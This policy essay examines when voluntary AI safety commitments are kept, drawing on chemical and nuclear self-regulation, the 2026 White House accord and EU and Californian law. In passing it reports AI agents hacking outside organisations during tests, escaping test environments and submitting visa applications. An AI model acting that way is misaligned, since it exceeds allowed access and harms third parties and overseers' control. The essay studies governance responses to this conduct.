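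## What makes non-binding guidance effective?

Companies seem mostly to keep the voluntary promises that already suit them. A simple model of the decision helps to show what would make them keep the others. A developer complies with a piece of guidance when

C < pL + B

Here C is the cost of complying, including any ground lost to rivals, p is the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and L is what the developer loses if they do. B is any benefit the developer gets only by complying, such as business from customers who insist on compliance.

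### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Two equally strong developers have promised to let outsiders test each new model for four weeks before launch. The testing costs $2 million, and a developer that waits while its rival launches also loses $8 million in sales, so C is $10 million. Outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a breach, which would cost the developer $30 million in lost trust and contracts, so the expected loss, pL, is $6 million. Cautious customers add a benefit of $1 million, which brings the total pressure to comply to $7 million. This is less than $10 million, so the developer breaks its promise.

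The developer complies once the chance of discovery rises above 30%. At 40%, for example, the pressure is $13 million. If the chance stays at 20%, the developer complies only if the loss exceeds $45 million. In the formula, a 1% chance of losing $900 million has the same effect as a 30% chance of losing $30 million. But nobody can impose a $900 million fine under voluntary guidance, so the guidance usually has to work by making breaches easier to discover.

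If the rival waits, the developer no longer risks falling behind, but by waiting too it gives up the $8 million it could take from the rival by launching first. The table shows one developer's result in millions of dollars, first when any discovered breach costs $30 million, and then when that cost rises to $60 million if the rival has kept its word.

| Who waits | Every breach costs the same | A lone breach costs double |
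|---|---|---|
| Both | −1 | −1 |
| Only the rival | +2 | −4 |
| Only this developer | −9 | −9 |
| Neither | −6 | −6 |

If every breach carries the same penalty, launching early gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore launch early and end up at −6, although both would prefer −1, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the penalty doubles for a developer that breaches alone, each does better by matching its rival's choice. This is an assurance problem, in which each will comply if it expects the other to. The penalty for breaching alone could plausibly be higher because critics can point to a competitor that kept the same promise.

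The two problems need different remedies. In an assurance problem, a common start date and reliable news that the rival is waiting may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that gets the same news only learns that it has a chance to get ahead, so somebody has to raise p, L or B.

It is hard to tell whether frontier developers face an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both say in their frameworks that some safeguards may depend on what competitors do. A company in an assurance problem would say this, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma also has good reason to, because it provides an excuse for not adopting the safeguards. We could distinguish the two by seeing whether the company adopts a safeguard once its rivals verifiably have.

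### The levers

Most early AI guidance did little to change any of these terms. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University surveyed 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019 (*How soft law is used in AI governance*, Brookings, 2021). Only about 30% publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcing or implementing the programme. That figure probably overstates enforcement because it includes internal committees and procedures, though some programmes may have had mechanisms they didn't publicise. The survey predates the frontier pledges and covers all kinds of AI.

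| Lever | Term it mainly changes | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Precise wording, dates and a named responsible person | Raises p, and raises L for the person named | The company can follow the letter and miss the purpose |
| Public reporting | Raises p | The company writes the report |
| Outside verification | Raises p, and B if customers trust the result | The checker may depend on the company |
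| Government purchasing | Raises B; lost contracts add to L | Weak for companies that sell little to governments |
| Insurance | Raises B through lower premiums, and L through lost cover | The insurer needs good data on the risk |
| Investors | Raise L by selling shares or charging more for capital | They may reward the signature and ignore the conduct |
| Industry membership | Raises L through embarrassment or expulsion; lowers C when members share methods | Associations dislike punishing the members who fund them |
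| Whistleblower channels | Raise p | Staff won't use them if they fear for their jobs |

Watermarks show why wording matters. Laws and policies often require "robust" marks on AI-generated content without saying how much editing a mark must survive. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tested four marking systems from Google and Meta on five outputs each. For text and audio, the detectors found the mark in nine of ten original samples but in only one of 20 samples after simple changes such as paraphrasing or added noise. For images and video, they found it in 19 of 20 altered samples. The test was tiny and partly used open stand-ins for commercial products, but the difference is large. Under such wording, a company could call any of the four systems robust. Nemecek and colleagues add that a company gains good publicity just by announcing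 a watermark, while a company that marks its output thoroughly may lose users to rivals that don't.

A whistleblower channel can raise p considerably because staff see things that outsiders can't. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a breach, and an employee has a separate 25% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40%. In the example above, that is enough to make the developer comply.

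Nemecek and colleagues point to the US system for government purchases of encryption products. Accredited private laboratories test the products against a published standard, NIST validates the results and lists them publicly, and government buyers require this validation. A company can decline to take part, but it loses those sales. AI buyers could similarly base their requirements on existing guidance. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) argues that soft-law standards can promote responsible purchasing of AI.

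Ball proposes a larger benefit. Developers that choose to accept oversight by government-authorised private bodies would receive protection from lawsuits for damages when customers misuse their models. This would raise B, but it would also reduce the pressure that the fear of lawsuits creates. The exchange improves safety only if the private bodies demand more than that fear would have achieved. Competition for developers' business could also lead these bodies to lower their standards, and Ball includes safeguards against this.

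### Rewriting a vague commitment

Here is a vague promise, modelled on the Seoul text:

> We will involve outside experts in testing our models, as appropriate.

A checkable version might read:

> This promise covers every model that outscores all our released models on the tests listed in our safety framework. Before anyone except staff and appointed testers can use such a model, an evaluator in which we have no financial interest will test it for at least 20 working days. Within five working days of launch, our chief safety officer will publish the evaluator's name, the dates of access and a summary that the evaluator has approved. If we break any of these terms, the chief safety officer will announce it and explain why by the same deadline.

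A journalist could check most of this by looking at the dates and calling the evaluator, which raises p. The named officer can't later claim that someone else was responsible for publishing. The last sentence allows for emergencies but makes each exception visible, so the company has less need for a phrase like "as appropriate".

The new wording also has drawbacks. It doesn't specify what the company must do with the evaluator's findings, so a company could keep the promise and still launch a model that the evaluator considers dangerous. It also raises C, and some companies that would sign the vague version would refuse this one. Losing them may be acceptable, since the public learns very little from a signature on the vague version.

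### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

The US chemical industry in effect ran a long trial of voluntary rules with almost no penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme with ten principles and over 100 management practices, and required every member to join.

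The programme had few requirements that anyone could check. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that members had to keep reducing waste but set their own targets, and a plan to save office paper could have qualified. Each company assessed itself once a year, and no outsider had to verify the result. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

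In the model's terms, p and L were both close to zero. But companies benefited from joining, because outsiders saw all members as equally responsible, whatever they did. Some investment funds rewarded companies for adopting such standards. The model therefore predicts that polluting companies would join and change little.

Other scholars were more optimistic, arguing that executives would shame laggards at meetings, that new norms would change what managers valued, and that members would teach one another cheaper ways to cut pollution. These influences also fit the formula, since they would raise L and B and lower C, but they might have been strong enough to make formal penalties unnecessary.

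King and Lenox tested the two views using the toxic emissions that 3,606 US facilities were required by law to report from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. From 1990 on, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members.

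Members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, a method that relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They are therefore more confident that the programme didn't speed up improvement than that it slowed it down. The codes also covered more than emissions, and members may have made more progress in other areas, such as preparing for accidents.

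The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, members kept improving at about their old pace, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, a voluntary code can have its main effect on companies that never signed it, and comparing signatories with non-signatories would miss that benefit.

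The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, cited more favourable research on Responsible Care, which credited the programme's success to peer pressure from executives of leading firms. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox's results describe only the earlier version of the programme. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King concludes that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

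### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear companies set up a much stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants. Rees gives the classic account of the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and treats it as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the fact that an accident at the worst plant could have ruined even the best operator.

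The National Commission described in 2011 how an inspection worked:

1. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. Some were permanent inspectors and others were on loan from the industry. The visiting peers could not come from the company under inspection.
2. The institute graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5.
3. Once a year, INPO's president showed every plant's grade to all the chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
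4. The industry's mutual insurer looked at the grades and charged the best plants lower premiums. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none had ever left.

The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backs the work of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes INPO's own account of its work. INPO now has 22 members, including every company licensed to run a US nuclear plant, and its budget of about $110 million comes mainly from their dues. It can suspend a member that won't fix serious problems. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules without reporting it, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out.

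The clearest example of these levers working together is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, so it sent more inspectors and more letters. INPO could not close the plant itself, but its concerns prompted the regulator, the NRC, to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan to restart, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

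By 2011, the industry's plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and collective radiation accident rates were a sixth of what they had been in the 1980s. It is unclear how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every operator belonged to it and the NRC was inspecting the same plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has said that INPO and the NRC did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

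INPO departs from two of the levers in the table. It keeps its grades secret, arguing that staff speak frankly only in confidence, and it discourages inspectors from working through checklists. This can work because the other chief executives, the insurer and, in serious cases, the regulator are well informed and act on the findings. Skilled inspectors also use their judgement where precise rules would otherwise be needed. AI guidance that lacks such people has a greater need for publicity and exact wording.

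### The threat of legislation

A company may also comply to prevent legislation. This adds a benefit to the model, but the whole industry shares it, so each company is tempted to leave compliance to others.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new law would cost each of five developers $100 million, and that if all five complied with the guidance, the chance of the law would fall from 50% to 10%, which is worth $40 million to each. If each contributes equally, one developer's compliance lowers the chance by eight percentage points, which is worth $8 million to it. With the $7 million of pressure from the first example, the total is $15 million, more than the $10 million cost, so the developer complies. With 20 developers, one developer's compliance lowers the chance by only two points, which is worth $2 million. The total is then $9 million, so the developer breaks its promise, although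 all 20 would be better off if they all complied. The threat of a law also stops encouraging compliance if legislators lose interest in passing one.

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied industry agreements in two sectors under European environmental policy. They found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves, but governments supervised the agreements only weakly once the agreements had prevented the legislation. One sector then performed better than the other, which they attribute to different market incentives. The threat of legislation was therefore less reliable at getting companies to keep their promises than at getting them to make promises in the first place.

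Responsible Care fits this finding. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, mentions the argument that the industry started the programme to head off "an avalanche of regulation". If so, the threat of regulation was strong enough to create the programme but not to make members improve faster than other companies.

The voluntary plan for coal ash is a worse case. The National Commission reports that after political opposition blocked US regulation of the ash, electric companies offered the plan and the federal environmental agency stopped pursuing regulation. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. One accident doesn't prove that the plan failed everywhere, but the agency had given up its best means of making companies follow the plan.

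Some writers go further and say that self-regulation works only under a credible threat. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* calls this a widespread assumption in the literature on public policy. The evidence here supports the weaker claim that the threat helps most when it remains after companies have signed. A legislature could maintain the threat by setting a date to review compliance and drafting a bill beforehand.

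### Limits of the comparison with AI

King and Lenox could measure the effect of Responsible Care because US law already required factories to report their emissions. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable record exists for AI, so a frontier code as weak as early Responsible Care could go on for years without anyone being able to show that it was weak.

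The nuclear industry had unusual advantages. Its plants stood at fixed sites and used a few known designs, and regulation limited competition between their owners, so being careful put a company at little disadvantage. The National Commission thought that even the oil industry would need a modified version of INPO, because oil companies were more varied, guarded their technology and worried about antitrust law. Frontier AI has few companies, as nuclear power does, but is more like oil in most other respects. Antitrust law can limit how far competitors may punish one another, and Ball notes that it can also make sharing safety information risky unless a third party handles it.

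Nuclear operators also can't run a plant without a federal licence. An AI developer can stay outside a voluntary scheme and still release a model, and a foreign developer can publish weights that Americans download. Expulsion from an AI industry body would therefore hurt a developer much less than losing good standing with INPO would hurt a nuclear operator.

Even the nuclear arrangement may be less secure than it was. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable, which concluded that developments over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence. If the regulator weakens while INPO's inspections continue unchanged, the plants' safety record over the next decade will be better evidence of what peer pressure and insurance can do on their own.

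## What has the White House accord of September 2026 required so far?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six US companies signed a short safety pledge at the White House. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. The pledge had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to several. The first is 31 December, so it is too early to say whether anyone has complied. We can still judge from the wording how easily outsiders will notice if a company doesn't.

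### One text with two names

Trump published the accord on Truth Social as a page of text and a page of signatures. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which describes its contents fairly. Its other name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, reflects an executive order of the same day that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The accord therefore covers the frontier models that companies train and sell now, rather than future systems far more intelligent than people.

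Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how far it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or otherwise getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
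2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them regardless.

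The second and fourth layers improve on the eight promises of 2023, which included neither a board committee nor a duty to fix what an auditor finds. That same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Such cases are the reason for involving the board, since a committee that hears directly from the safety staff makes it harder for executives to ignore a warning, provided its members are independent of those executives.

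The clause on hacking also responds to recent tests, disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which models reached systems outside the test environment.

The four layers cover only two of the five subjects that matter most for a frontier developer, safety testing and outside checks. They don't deal with training data, publication or the release of weights. Developers can't monitor open-weight models after release, so the first layer fits those models badly, which matters for Meta.

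### Who signed

The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed the White House commitments of 2023. They have their own safety frameworks but aren't subject to the accord's deadlines.

The September reports list xAI as a signatory, but the December reports list SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in its place, so it is slightly unclear which company signed. This affects the fourth layer, because the signatory's board has to provide the independent committee.

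Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", but it has no penalty for a company that breaks it. Two signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, called it a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean Sacks thought the job was done.

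### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, says it is meant to put the accord into operation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of the three vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. His appointment is a little surprising, because five days earlier Trump had left the FTC off his list of agencies that could deal with misuse of models. The other vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, and Scott Kupor. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

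The task force acted before it had formally met. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman named this incident as the reason for the task force's first "action". Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not base the warning on the accord's text, which sets no deadline for reporting incidents.

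At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter. This began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology, which will end around 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, sets out who does what:

- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord.
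- Michael is building a system through which companies will give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.
- The president's council of science advisers is writing a report on AI risk. It will cover three areas: cyber threats and the protection of critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models and accountability for them.

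The White House said the meeting did not cover new legislation or regulation. According to Daws, Clayton may instead let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning their own standards authority, so the task force could end up approving a body the companies had designed without it.

### The deadlines of 3 December

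Clayton and the three vice chairs met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published the resulting dates that evening. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes much of the official wording.

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check | What the wording leaves open |
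|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has a team | The team's size and powers, and whether an existing team counts |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it | The auditor's access, the scope of the work, and when it ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process and timetable for internal controls | The document itself | Which "critical areas" the controls must cover |
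| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them | How high the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | Whether the company says the committee met | What happens if it doesn't meet, and who counts as independent |

The promise to announce a process is the easiest to check because it is the only one a company must keep in public. On 1 January, readers can see which of the six companies have made an announcement and compare their timetables. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December.

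The content of these announcements is harder to judge. According to the White House, the controls will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on Semafor's account of the meeting, notes that nobody has fully defined those areas yet. One company could include the biological and chemical risks named in September while another covered only hacking, and both could claim to have met the deadline.

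The wording on hacking also changed slightly between September and December. The original clause covered models that hack or get into systems in "unintended" ways, while the December statement uses "unexpected". The two can differ, since after the incidents of 2026 a company may well expect that a test agent will sometimes break out of its environment, even though the company doesn't intend this. Perhaps nobody meant anything by the change, but an auditor would need to know which word applies.

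The companies have agreed on a date for hiring an auditor, but not for starting or finishing an audit. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December 2026 that schedules the first report for 2028. The auditor's job is also unclear. In September it was to assess whether the company's controls work, which calls for an audit. In December it was to "monitor model safety", which could mean just evaluating the model, so a company could hire a firm for whichever is easier.

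Another difficulty is that the auditor and the internal team should be in place by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due. Until then, an auditor may have only the company's older policies to audit against. If the board committee meets on 31 January, the day the standards are due, it could confirm that the company has hired an auditor and written its standards, but it could hardly know yet whether the controls work.

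The commitment on the board committee also has the weakest wording. The White House said that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet, but The News International and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) both list the meeting among the things companies must do. Under the White House's wording, a company whose committee first met in March could still say it had kept the commitment, provided it had aimed for January.

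A company could therefore meet every firm deadline without making its models any safer. It could rename an existing safety group, sign a contract with an auditor for work in 2028, announce a brief timetable, and write down its current practices as the minimum standard. The large developers probably won't all do this, but outsiders couldn't easily distinguish a company that did from a diligent one unless the companies published their auditors' names, instructions and reporting dates.

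The accord may require more of some signatories than of others. OpenAI already had an internal safety group that reviewed models before release. When METR reviewed Nvidia's safety framework in December 2025, the framework had no capability thresholds and didn't specify when the company would test its models. Writing serious minimum standards by the end-of-January deadline would therefore be a bigger change for Nvidia than for OpenAI.

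### The case that the dates matter

Supporters can point to how quickly the process moved from a page of undated promises to a task force, a working group and a schedule, all within ten weeks. Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement". Even before any dates were set, Londono (2026), in the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the framework in many ways a positive step, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

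Earlier pledges give this case some support. The Seoul deadline seems to have led several companies to publish safety frameworks sooner, though it did much less to improve their quality. The accord's dates will probably have a similar effect. Most of the six companies will probably produce a team, a contract and a document, since a company that produced nothing would stand out in such a small group.

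Common dates also help with the assurance problem, in which each company will act if it expects its rivals to act too. A company that hires a strict auditor in December can see in January whether the other five have done the same. Faisal reports that the companies and the task force will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association. This gives the companies a regular place to compare progress. Amazon and Microsoft also belong to the forum, so they could follow the work and perhaps join later.

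### The case that nothing follows from a missed date

Critics reply that a company can miss any of these dates without a penalty. The day after the signing, a Newsweek commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), objected to relying on morality to regulate such a dangerous technology, and suggested that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR the same day that the only way to reduce the risks is through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". The December deadlines don't address either objection, because they set no consequences for companies that miss them.

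The threat of legislation sometimes makes companies keep voluntary promises, but that threat is weak here. The accord refers to possible laws, but Trump opposes new federal rules, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus on them "elusive".

A company that doesn't comply still takes some risk. The administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order in June, so the companies know that it can hurt them without a new AI law. A missed deadline would also embarrass the president, who has presented the accord as his own achievement. But this pressure depends on whether officials are paying attention and how they feel about a particular company, so it could be heavy for a company the White House dislikes and slight for one it favours.

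The task force's timetable makes follow-up less certain. Its 120 days end less than two weeks after the January deadline, when few auditors are likely to have finished. It is unclear who in the government would then ask for the results.

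## When does voluntary guidance acquire legal force?

The White House accord has no penalty of its own, but voluntary guidance can have legal consequences in other ways. Legislators may let companies show that they comply with a law by following a code, or require them to follow the safety policies they publish. Courts may treat a false promise as deception, or use guidance to decide how careful a company should have been. Governments can also write guidance into their contracts when they buy AI.

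### The EU code as a way to show compliance

The EU's AI Act gives providers of the most capable models a general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice explains in more detail how to do so. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that providers can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

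PYMNTS reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, signing the code creates no "presumption of conformity with the AI Act". Breaking the code isn't an offence in itself, because a company's legal obligations come from the Act.

Signing the code mainly changes how the EU's AI Office supervises a company. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they follow the code. Other providers must report what they do instead, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, and may face more requests for information and access to their models. The code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that following the code may reduce a fine. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

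In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It had listed 28 in April, but the eight organisations that have since dropped off the list are lesser-known and one has joined, so the fall is weak evidence about frontier developers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act. It said that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Nvidia are not on the list either.

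Lawyers have begun to read the EU's code of practice much as they would a statute. One of its commitments requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets that commitment by its ordinary meaning, surrounding text and purpose, and turns it into a checklist. A company would then find it hard to defend a loose reading of the commitment.

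Following the code may not always be enough to comply with the AI Act. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models use, including during development, while the code seems to contain an exemption. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that the Ombudswoman has asked the Commission to explain.

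### EU enforcement in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported in late August that the Office's first move was to send questions to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

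OpenAI and Anthropic face the closest scrutiny because their agents hacked outside organisations during tests. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

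The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. But the Commission can point to its guidelines, quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which say that a model's lifecycle begins with its main pretraining run and that providers must assess systemic risk continuously from then on. EU courts would have the final say. If they side with the lawyers, the Act will be weakest during development, when the most serious incidents of 2026 took place.

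### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, went further by making companies obey their own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the act's requirement that a large frontier developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The company still chooses its own thresholds, but it breaks the law if it ignores them after publishing them.

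The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. These include documents such as NIST's guidance, which are still not binding because the company need not adopt any particular standard.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and private citizens can't sue under the act, according to the National Law Review. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

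The first public dispute came in February 2026. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The argument was partly about whether OpenAI's rules were clear, and the group said that if they weren't, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". As the dispute shows, SB 53 puts a court in the awkward position of interpreting rules written by the company it is judging.

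SB 53 also didn't cover the summer's most prominent incident, OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) links this gap to the governor's decision to veto a broader bill, SB 1047, and sign a narrower one. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that SB 1047 would have required audits, and says SB 53 merely provides "disclosure of intentions". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) likewise objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

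A Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), makes the best case for this design. Legislating too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime by letting companies design their own safeguards and giving public bodies the means to check what they report. The checking is still the weaker part of the design. The report says that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Because the report is a guide to implementation, it offers little evidence on whether companies have become safer. One contributor has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

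On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Two other states have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which California's does not. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

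### False promises as deception

US consumer law forbids companies from misleading people about things that matter to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal rule, and state attorneys general enforce their states' versions. These laws can apply to a voluntary pledge without an AI statute, even if the pledge itself carries no penalty.

A company's legal risk from statements about its safety practices depends on their wording. A company that tells customers an outside evaluator tested its model for 20 days, when no evaluator did, has made a false statement of fact. If it had said only that it "aims to involve outside experts", a prosecutor would have to show that it never meant to, which is much harder. Under the White House accord, a company that announced an auditor it hadn't hired would therefore run a greater legal risk than one whose board committee failed to meet.

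State officials have started to use these laws against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general sued the company on 1 June 2026, alleging deceptive practices (Faegre Drinker, 2026). *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (The Innovation Attorney) reports that the suit also names Sam Altman personally and that a group of other states served a subpoena on 12 June. After the Hugging Face hack, another coalition wrote to OpenAI that its actions may have violated consumer protection, privacy and other laws, and told it to preserve its records (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). These allegations do not establish that breaking a safety pledge is deceptive. A court could decide that a pledge only stated an intention, or that no customer relied on it.

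### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

A person or company harmed by a model may sue the developer for negligence. The claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. Guidance matters to the second requirement because it helps a court decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

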